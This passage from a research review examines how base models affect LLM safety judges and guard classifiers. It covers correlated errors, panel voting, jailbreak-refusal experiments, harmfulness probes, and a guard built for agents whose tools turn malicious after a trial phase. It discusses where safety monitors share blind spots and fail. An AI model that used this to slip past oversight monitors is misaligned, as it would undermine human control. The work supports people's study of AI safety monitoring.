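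None of these comparisons reports how often the judges agree. The table gives the most and least accurate judge in each, and the limits their accuracies place on how often the two could disagree.

| Comparison | Most accurate | Least accurate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CompanionSafe* | Llama Guard 3, 73.5% | Qwen3Guard, 67.0% | 6.5% to 59.5% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 83.2% | Selene Mini, 76.1% | 7.2% to 40.7% |
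| Lv and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 91.1% | InternVL3-8B, 85.9% | 5.2% to 23.0% |

The upper limits are too high to be informative. The lower limits are more useful because they hold no matter how the judges' mistakes overlap. But they include chance differences between training runs, and a gap of a few points on a small test set is weak evidence about base models in general.

Accuracy before training did not always predict which model would be more accurate afterward. In the image experiment, InternVL3-8B was 79.1% accurate before training and Qwen3-VL-8B was 70.6%. After training on the same examples, Qwen led by more than five points. Lv and colleagues suggest that the two models may differ in how they represent several images at once or how well they follow instructions. If so, the base model contributed an ability to read the images, which has little to do with what it classifies as harmful.

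In the text experiment of Arazzi and colleagues, training on the same data raised the accuracy of all three judges but didn't change their ranking. Mistral-7B went from 62.8% to 83.2%, Llama-3.1-8B from 61.9% to 81.2%, and Selene Mini from 57.4% to 76.1%. The training didn't bring the judges closer in accuracy, as the gap between first and last grew slightly, from about 5 to about 7 points. The starting scores are hard to interpret because about 60.5% of the dataset is safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would have done about as well as any of the three did before training.

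Selene Mini is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developer had trained further as a general-purpose evaluator. It scored 5.1 points lower than the Llama model despite sharing its pretraining, while Llama and Mistral, which were pretrained separately, scored only 2 points apart. *CompanionSafe* reports a similar result. Qwen3Guard, which already had safety training, scored 67.0%, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and its F1 was more than five points lower.

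By contrast, Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard's earlier safety training helped it learn a new definition of toxicity. One possible explanation is that Qwen3Guard's earlier labels fit the dangers of companion apps less well. With a single seed, though, chance could explain at least the small difference in accuracy. Llama Guard 3, which also had earlier safety training, was the best of the three in *CompanionSafe*, so earlier training as a judge does not reliably help or hurt.

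The training method can matter more than the choice among similar base models. Arazzi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model less than a tenth the size of the others, with an objective aimed directly at classification. It reached 90.1%, seven points above the best of the larger models. The reason for this gap isn't clear, because Alderete and colleagues found that switching between a classification head and a written verdict made almost no difference.

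### A comparison with full fine-tuning

The gap between reward models might have survived only because LoRA changes the base model less than full fine-tuning would. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a guard paper, is relevant here, although its subject is quite different from ordinary content moderation. It introduces a judge for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In its scenario, a malicious tool behaves normally while the agent tries it out and does harm only on a later call. The judge receives a structured summary of three trial calls, including counts of warnings and mismatches, together with the action the agent now proposes, and labels that action as high or low risk.

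Yan and colleagues trained this judge from six base models by full fine-tuning. They used the same input for each and tested them on 1,970 episodes by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. Their results include a word-count classifier trained on the same input, which has no pretraining and so shows how well a classifier can do by learning from the labels alone.

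| Starting point | Malicious actions accepted | Benign actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| CWM-32B | 5.2% | 40.4% |
| Word counts, no pretraining | 9.1% | 17.7% |

The judge built on Mistral-7B rejected 5.0% of benign actions and the one built on CWM-32B rejected 40.4%, so they must have disagreed on at least 35% of those actions. On malicious actions, their error rates were only one point apart. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't make base models interchangeable. CWM-32B is the largest of the six base models, so a lack of size can't explain its high rejection rate on benign actions.

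However, the results varied widely across test sets. Yan and colleagues score each judge out of 100, subtracting twice the first error rate and 1.5 times the second. Mistral's score averaged 84 but ranged from 61 to 100 across the five test sets. CWM-32B averaged 39, with a standard deviation of 38. Each judge also had its own threshold, chosen on the training data, and a badly placed threshold could produce many rejections even if the judge ranked the actions well. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect unstable training or calibration.

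The word-count classifier further complicates the case for a strong prior. It rejected slightly fewer benign actions than the Llama judge but accepted about twice as many malicious ones. A classifier can therefore learn much of this task from the labels without any prior concept of harm. That may be less true of ordinary safety judging, where prompts don't come with their warning signs already counted.

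### Cases that the labels don't cover

The base model should matter most where the training labels give little guidance. The reward models fit that expectation, since preference data hardly covers what the greatest thing in the world is. The encoder and decoder that Alderete and colleagues trained on the same labels fit it too. They were similarly accurate on familiar prompts, but their flagging rates imply that they disagreed on at least 26% of the harmless prompts that look alarming. Seed noise may account for part of that disagreement.

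A much smaller experiment tested two judges far outside their training data. A researcher trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on the same set of roughly 1,800 code examples, labelled 100 for insecure and 0 for secure. The judges then scored answers to everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy. The answers came from two copies of a larger Gemma model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on secure code. Training on insecure code can also worsen a model's advice on unrelated subjects.

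On answers that differed only subtly, the Gemma judge gave 47 to the copy trained on insecure code and 12 to the other, while the Llama judge gave 82 and 35. Both judges ranked the copies in the same order, but the Llama judge scored both higher. With a cut-off of 40, the judges would give the same verdicts. With a cut-off of 60, only the Llama judge would flag the copy trained on insecure code. With a cut-off of 30, both judges would flag that copy, but only the Llama judge would also flag the other. A separate threshold for each judge would remove this disagreement, so it isn't evidence that the base models had different concepts of harm.

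Without fine-tuning, a prompted Gemma-2-2B couldn't tell the two copies' answers apart, so training on the code labels was essential. But those labels contained nothing about food or pregnancy. To generalize from insecure code to bad advice, the judge may have relied on features the base model already had, or on a stylistic trait that the code and the advice shared.

The base models didn't help the judges recognise a new kind of security flaw. Python's `eval` and `exec` commands run whatever text they receive as code, and programmers have long warned against using them on untrusted input. No training example contained either command, and both judges passed a test program with this kind of flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model working from a prompt, caught it. Both base models had probably seen such warnings in pretraining, so if their priors filled gaps in the labels, the judges should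 have had a good chance of catching the flaw. This is only weak evidence against a strong prior, because it comes from one flaw and two small models. A comparison of the two judges' verdicts would have counted their shared mistake as agreement.

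## How much of the prior is common to all base models, and how much belongs to one pretraining run?

Some of a base model's influence on a judge's verdicts is common to all base models, and some is specific to that model. The specific part could come from the model's pretraining text or from chance events during pretraining. The closest experiment on this question used small chat models rather than judges.

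### Pretraining on the same data again

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of pretraining text and filtering. For each recipe, they took three base models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to make 150 chat models.

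Each chat model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past safety training. A model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so the researchers collected 20 responses to each prompt and used WildGuard to count how many were not refusals. A model's profile is its set of non-refusal rates across all the prompts. Two models that often fail to refuse the same prompts have strongly correlated profiles.

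Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they estimated ρ, the reliability of a profile based on all 20 responses. For models *a* and *b* with a measured correlation of *r*,

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

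For one pair built on the same base model, *r* was 0.933, or 0.985 after dividing by a reliability of about 0.947. The averages for the whole experiment were as follows.

| What two chat models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations fell in the same order in all 25 recipes. Replacing one recipe's safety data with other public datasets barely changed the drop between runs, which was 0.175 before and 0.178 after.

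Reusing a seed does not recreate the same model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, but tiny differences in the GPUs' arithmetic grew during training. Chat models built on these three runs correlated at 0.844 across runs, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The part of the prior specific to one run is therefore largely accidental.

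The correlation of 0.779 between models with neither in common suggests that most of a profile is common to all of them, though much of this agreement could arise because some prompts are more effective against any model. To check, the researchers used 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated the effect of every template and every request, and subtracted both. Across 24 of the recipes, the residuals had an average correlation of 0.421 between runs of the same recipe and 0.365 between recipes. The models therefore agree mostly about which templates are effective and which requests to refuse, and much less about particular combinations.

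For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues traced part of the difference between runs to a single number per prompt, the projection of the last token's layer 13 activation onto one direction. When they replaced this number in one model with the value from a model built on another run, the correlation between the two models rose about halfway to the level expected for models from the same run.

### Which prompts fail, and how often

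The data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on. Chang and colleagues took each model's average non-refusal rate, corrected it for WildGuard's errors, and split the variation between models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the seed used in safety training for 19%.

The two analyses differ because a correlation does not measure differences in average rates. Suppose model A wrongly complies with three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and model B does so 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their rates correlate perfectly across the prompts, although B's are 20 percentage points higher. Model C, with rates of 50%, 30% and 10%, has the same average as A, but its rates correlate with A's at −1. A data recipe can raise or lower all of a model's rates together, as in B, while the pretraining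 run changes how the rates vary from prompt to prompt.

The recipes' average rates also varied little, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so the recipe explained about half of a modest difference.

An operator could correct a change like the one from A to B by moving the judge's cut-off, but that would not correct a change like the one from A to C.

The split between the data recipe and the base model is much less certain than the correlations. The 95% intervals run from 12% to 70% for the recipe and from 16% to 59% for the base model. When refusals were counted with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, the base model accounted for more of the variation than the recipe (49% against 23%), but the order of the three correlations stayed the same.

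WildGuard's errors affect the whole experiment. In an audit, human annotators agreed with only about 53% of its non-refusal labels. If WildGuard made the same mistakes on similar responses, it would exaggerate how alike two models from the same run are. When humans labeled responses from four of the models, there was still a difference between runs. It was 0.156 (with a wide interval of 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 using WildGuard's labels for the same responses.

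### The same experiment with judges

These are small chat models that refuse or comply, so the results may not carry over to judges. A chat model may comply because it doesn't recognise the harmful request inside a jailbreak, or because it recognises it but has learned to be helpful. A judge also trains directly on the question it has to answer, which could reduce the effect of chance differences between pretraining runs. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the drop in correlation between runs was about 0.10 instead of 0.17.

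In the BERT experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the pretraining seed added much less disagreement than the fine-tuning seed caused, which is another reason for caution. BERT was used as a classifier, as a judge is, so the effect of a pretraining run on judges may be closer to this result than to the result for chat models.

To find out, a researcher could fine-tune the same 75 base models on one set of safety labels, with two seeds each, and measure the log-odds of "unsafe" instead of the non-refusal rate. A judge always gives the same score for the same prompt, so no correction for sampling noise would be needed. Correlations should be calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts, since the labels would otherwise make all the judges look alike. Adding a second set of labels would create a crossed design, which would show whether the pretraining run matters more or less than the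 definition of harm.

Such an experiment would take fairly little compute, because the base models already exist. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to repeat one pretraining run and about 30 to safety-train each model in the main experiment.

### What models from different companies have in common

All 150 chat models have the same architecture and size, so they may be more alike than base models from different companies. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on another, where random choices would give 13%.

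On the larger leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

This measure would not work for a judge that only answers "safe" or "unsafe", because two judges that are both wrong about an item always give the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculated the probability that two models would agree if each picked an answer according to its own probabilities, then corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracy. When there are only two answers and the models give no probabilities, their measure is the same as error consistency.

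Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because better models are more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

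In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as right. A safety judge built on the same base model as the chatbot it monitors might overlook the same harms as the chatbot, but these experiments tested knowledge, not harm.

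Newer work suggests that choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They recorded the models' written answers and also trained linear probes on the activations to tell true claims from false ones. Training these probes resembles training classification heads as judges on different frozen base models, except that the labels are for truth instead of harm.

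The probes' errors were about as correlated between models as the errors in the written answers (0.28 and 0.25), so the models' similarity isn't just in how they phrase a verdict. Some of the correlation between the probes' errors may still come from the labelled claims used to train them.

Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula for how often two classifiers make the same mistake. If they miss harmful prompts at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

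both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of harmful prompts. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of prompts. For one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The shared misses would be 9.8% at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second. Choosing the second judge from a different family therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

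The measured effect was even smaller. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind of probe, the figure was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%). Error rates vary between models, so a less correlated partner can be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

### Why majority voting keeps shared errors

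A majority vote among several judges can correct a mistake only if most of them don't make it. Suppose each judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 prompts. In one case, all the errors are independent. In the other, every judge is wrong on the same 50 prompts, and each judge's other 50 errors fall independently among the remaining 950.

| Judges | Panel error, all errors independent | Panel error, half of each judge's errors shared |
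|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.1%. With shared errors, adding judges can bring the panel's error rate close to 5% but never below it. If the 50 shared errors come from something every base model learned in pretraining, such as a tendency to treat questions about drug doses as dangerous, building each judge on a different base model won't remove them.

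Correlated errors make a panel less useful than its size suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth when each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ:

effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine prompted models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while the predicted accuracy for independent judges was 94%.

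Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators had disagreed and treated the majority's answer as correct. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible answers.

A large panel can also seem more reliable than it is, because averaging makes its verdicts much more consistent but leaves them almost as biased as one judge's. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of one judge's level, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

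Pairwise correlations can understate how often models all fail on the same item, because a small set of such items has little effect on the correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended maths and coding problems, such shared failures were several times as common as pairwise correlations implied. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

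The best evidence on safety verdicts comes from *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), which had six open models from five families label items from six safety datasets, using only a prompt. On average, a model wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items. Requiring at least four of the six models to flag an item lowered this to 21.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 8.6%, so voting achieved about half the improvement that independent judges would have.

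Voting helped, so some errors were evidently specific to individual models. The shared errors may not all come from a common prior. None of the six models was a fine-tuned judge, so the result doesn't show how much of the overlap would remain after training on the same safety labels.

### Why judges on a panel disagree

Judges on a panel may often disagree because they are answering different questions rather than because their base models have different priors. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, combined seven safety judges to label about 563,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Two were fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard, and the other five were general models with different instructions. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, was only 0.23.

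The panel's pairwise figures suggest that much of this disagreement came from the judges' instructions, or rubrics. Two judges that ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but used different rubrics had a kappa of 0.033, barely better than chance. Two others that ran on models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a kappa of 0.668. One judge in the first pair produces a graded score that has to be converted into a yes-or-no label, so a poorly chosen cut-off may also have lowered that pair's agreement.

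Models can disagree even when they use the same rubric. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six models identical instructions and asked whether chatbot responses were safe. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For English responses to requests about violence and other obvious harms, alpha was 0.60. For responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people, it was −0.04, although pairs of judges gave the same verdict about 74% of the time.

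One strict judge could cause most of this. If five judges passed every response and the sixth flagged 80% of them, pairs would agree 73% of the time and alpha would be below zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 did label most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice. That reason looks more like company policy, learned in safety training, than something the model picked up from web text. In a majority vote, the other five judges would overrule it even if it was right.

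The training labels can also give judges shared errors. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels produced by much smaller models. These larger models were still right on about 72% of the test items that the small model got wrong but a large model trained on correct labels got right. Judges trained on the same flawed labels could still share some of the remaining errors, whatever their base models.

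A panel of judges built on different base models can cancel out the quirks of individual pretraining runs and the effects of individual companies' policies, provided that most of the judges don't share them. Measuring how much this helps would require two panels trained on the same labels with the same template. One would use a different base model for each judge, and the other would use the same base model with a different seed for each. If both panels made about the same number of errors, using different base models would have added little or nothing beyond what different seeds provide.

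The comparison needs reliable labels from outside the panel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal an error common to all of them without an external reference or further assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this by giving models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if no one knows which claim is true. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. A prior that makes every judge consistently treat dose questions as dangerous would therefore go undetected.

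## Can a model tell harmful from harmless text before it is trained as a judge?

A model can largely tell harmful from harmless text before it is trained as a judge, although easy test sets make it look better at this than it is. Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which can detect a prior even when every base model shares it. If a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in a model that has only been pretrained, the activations already contained some version of the distinction, and only the probe's few thousand weights were trained on safety labels.

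### How to build a harmfulness probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes for four base models with a fairly standard recipe. The first step is to choose which activations to record, and a probe usually needs only one layer and one token position. Tsatsos averaged the vectors of the prompt's last eight tokens, while many other researchers use only the last token. Both methods turn a prompt into a list of a few thousand numbers.

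Some of these numbers are always much larger than others, so Tsatsos rescaled each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training prompts. A logistic regression then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* for which

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

best fits the labels, where *x* is the rescaled activation. The result is much like a judge with a classification head, except that training has changed nothing below the head.

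A probe's success on its training prompts is weak evidence that the model can tell harmful from harmless text. Tsatsos had 450 prompts and at least 3,584 numbers for each. When there are more numbers per prompt than prompts, some set of weights will fit almost any labelling, even a random one. The probe has to work on new prompts, preferably of a kind missing from the training set.

The 450 prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts and uses the same alarming words in both. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe prompts together with the unsafe ones that share their vocabulary. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the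 seven training groups, because choosing the layer that did best on the test group would have inflated the result.

### Results for four base models

All four models were checkpoints saved before instruction tuning, so their developers had not yet trained them to refuse requests. On XSTest, the probes reached AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931. Tsatsos also trained the same kind of classifier on the text alone, which reached an AUC of 0.679 using word counts and 0.728 using counts of three- to five-character sequences. The probes beat the better of these text classifiers in every test group for every model, so the activations contain information about harm that word and character counts do not capture.

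A second test used prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. It included 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labeled safe, and 655 toxic ones. The probes were trained on all of XSTest and flagged a prompt when they gave it at least a 50% probability of being unsafe.

| Base model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
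| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Text only (characters) | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two margins of error overlap. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts, so they partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds. But the safe labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, and some of the flagged prompts may be borderline.

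By contrast, the probes flagged no more than 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, and separated them from the toxic prompts with AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998. A researcher who used only ordinary instructions as the harmless class would have concluded that base models separate harmful from harmless text almost perfectly.

The small judges that Alderete and colleagues trained may have inherited a similar weakness from their base models. But a classifier can also learn the weakness from labels if the training data contains few harmless prompts with alarming words.

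The probes' cut-offs didn't carry over between test sets either. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. So judge training could change many verdicts even if it only moved the cut-off.

### The trigger-word objection

A probe with a high score may only have learned the vocabulary and phrasing of one set of harmful prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found evidence of this in seven chat models. They trained probes on one dataset of harmful prompts, with ordinary instructions as the harmless class. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets. A simple classifier based on word counts was usually more than 95% accurate on the same kind of held-out test.

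To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased some of them to remove the typical wording of a harmful request, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests they relied on trigger words as well as phrasing.

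Safety training did not make the probes noticeably more robust. On one of the unfamiliar datasets, probes on three pretrained models caught 33% to 47% of harmful prompts, and probes on the instruction-tuned versions caught 34% to 43%.

These results show what the probes learned, but the activations may contain more information than that. Harmful and harmless prompts in this training data differ in topic, phrasing and style, and the labels don't indicate which difference matters. XSTest makes it much harder to separate the two by vocabulary, and probes trained on it clearly beat text-only classifiers on unfamiliar groups of prompts. Their smaller advantage on OR-Bench suggests that they still rely partly on surface differences rather than harmfulness.

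Wang and colleagues also asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe. The models correctly judged at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four datasets, including those on which the probes had failed. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to capture this understanding. The test does not establish this, because its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and a model that reacted only to alarming words would also have scored well. The models were also instruction-tuned, so their answers may reflect safety training.

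### When the distinction appears in pretraining

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless text using the last token's activations in base and chat models from five families. Accuracy passed 95% after the first few layers in both kinds of model. They argued that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that safety training connects those concepts to a response.

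However, the harmful prompts came from public safety datasets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so a classifier could have done well by recognising the chatbots' style rather than harmful content. Accuracy was already close to 80% after a single layer, which also suggests that it relied on surface features.

Some probes on pretrained models rely partly on vocabulary. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Pythia-2.8B, from a model family released without any instruction or safety training. They then found the tokens in the model's vocabulary that best matched the probe's direction. The top 20 included "bastard", "Warning" and the beginnings of "hypocrite" and "illegal", mixed with unrelated fragments. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, most of the top tokens were swear words and insults.

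Better evidence comes from sentences in which no single word is enough to show whether the text is harmful. For *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 pairs of sentences that differ in one or two mild words. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" her younger brother or to "humiliate" him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an "innocent" prisoner or a "guilty" one. The pairs fall into four types, based on motive, target, consequence and role, and the types share few of the words that distinguish the two sentences in a pair.

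A probe trained on three of the types and tested on the fourth was 84.8% accurate on average in the fully pretrained OLMo-2 1B, compared with 59.8% for a word-count classifier. The probe therefore can't have relied mainly on particular words. However, these sentences describe good and bad behaviour in the third person, while a judge mostly assesses requests. The result is therefore more direct evidence that the model makes a general moral distinction than that it has the concept of harm a judge needs.

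The developer of the OLMo models publishes checkpoints from partway through pretraining, so researchers can see when this distinction appears. Probes for single loaded words, such as "betrayed" against "greeted", were about 95% accurate after 4,000 training steps. Accuracy on an unfamiliar type of pair started near chance and reached about 82% by step 9,000. By then the model had processed roughly 19 billion of its 2.2 trillion pretraining tokens, less than 1%. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed the same series of checkpoints and found that the angles between six moral concepts also form early and then change gradually.

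Pretraining data affects how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on data that included example refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. Some versions of the data also had a special marker scattered through unsafe text. The earlier in pretraining this material was introduced, the more cleanly a linear probe separated safe from harmful web text, especially when the data included the marker. Developers can therefore build something like safety labels into the base model, and a model described as "only pretrained" may already have had a form of safety training.

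### How later training moves the harm direction

Many judges start from instruction-tuned models, so it matters whether the distinction between harmful and harmless text learned in pretraining survives instruction tuning. Tsatsos tested this by applying each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models derived from that base model. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The angles below show how far the harm direction rotated from its position in the base model.

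| Base model | AUC, base model | AUC and rotation, reasoning model | AUC and rotation, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC never fell by more than 0.011 and sometimes rose. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

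A simplified example shows how a direction can rotate while a fixed probe still works. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. In the base model, harmful prompts average (1, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0), and each number has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The harm direction runs along the first number, so the probe uses only that number and has an AUC of 0.92. Later training makes the second number informative too, moving the averages to (1, 0.58) and (−1, −0.58). The harm direction has rotated by 30°, but the first number is as informative as before, so the old probe still has an AUC of 0.92. A new probe could use both numbers and reach 0.95.

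Now suppose the averages rotate by 30° without moving further apart, to (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The old probe captures only cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, and its AUC falls to 0.89. The loss is still modest, and only a rotation close to 90° would reduce the probe's AUC to chance.

In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes don't use, although four models are too few to be sure. Tsatsos also computed 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of them rotated by similar amounts under this fine-tuning, so the rotation wasn't specific to harm.

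New probes fitted to the chat models show how much instruction tuning added. On XSTest, their AUCs were only 0.016 to 0.052 higher than those of the original probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the change ranged from -0.012 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to +0.113 for Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts was therefore present before instruction tuning, but in some models the tuning made alarming prompts noticeably easier to classify. Tsatsos ran the chat models without their usual chat format, which may have affected the results.

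Studies of moral concepts also find that later training changes what a model learned in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed three moral directions through 25 stages of OLMo-3's training. The directions came close to their final pretrained positions within the first 1,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40°, and the later stages left them almost unchanged. The effect can vary between developers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that post-training made language about care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, but made all five of the moral themes it measured harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

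### Frozen models against trained guards

If base models already separate harmful from harmless text well, a small classifier on a frozen model might do as well as a fine-tuned guard. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tests such a classifier, HERALD. At every layer, HERALD measures how closely the last token's activation aligns with a harm direction computed from labelled prompts. This value tends to rise steadily across layers for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. A network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt using seven features of the resulting curve, such as its final height and the layer at which it passes a threshold.

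| System | Average F1, eight test sets | F1, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Guard A | 78.0 | 66.1 |
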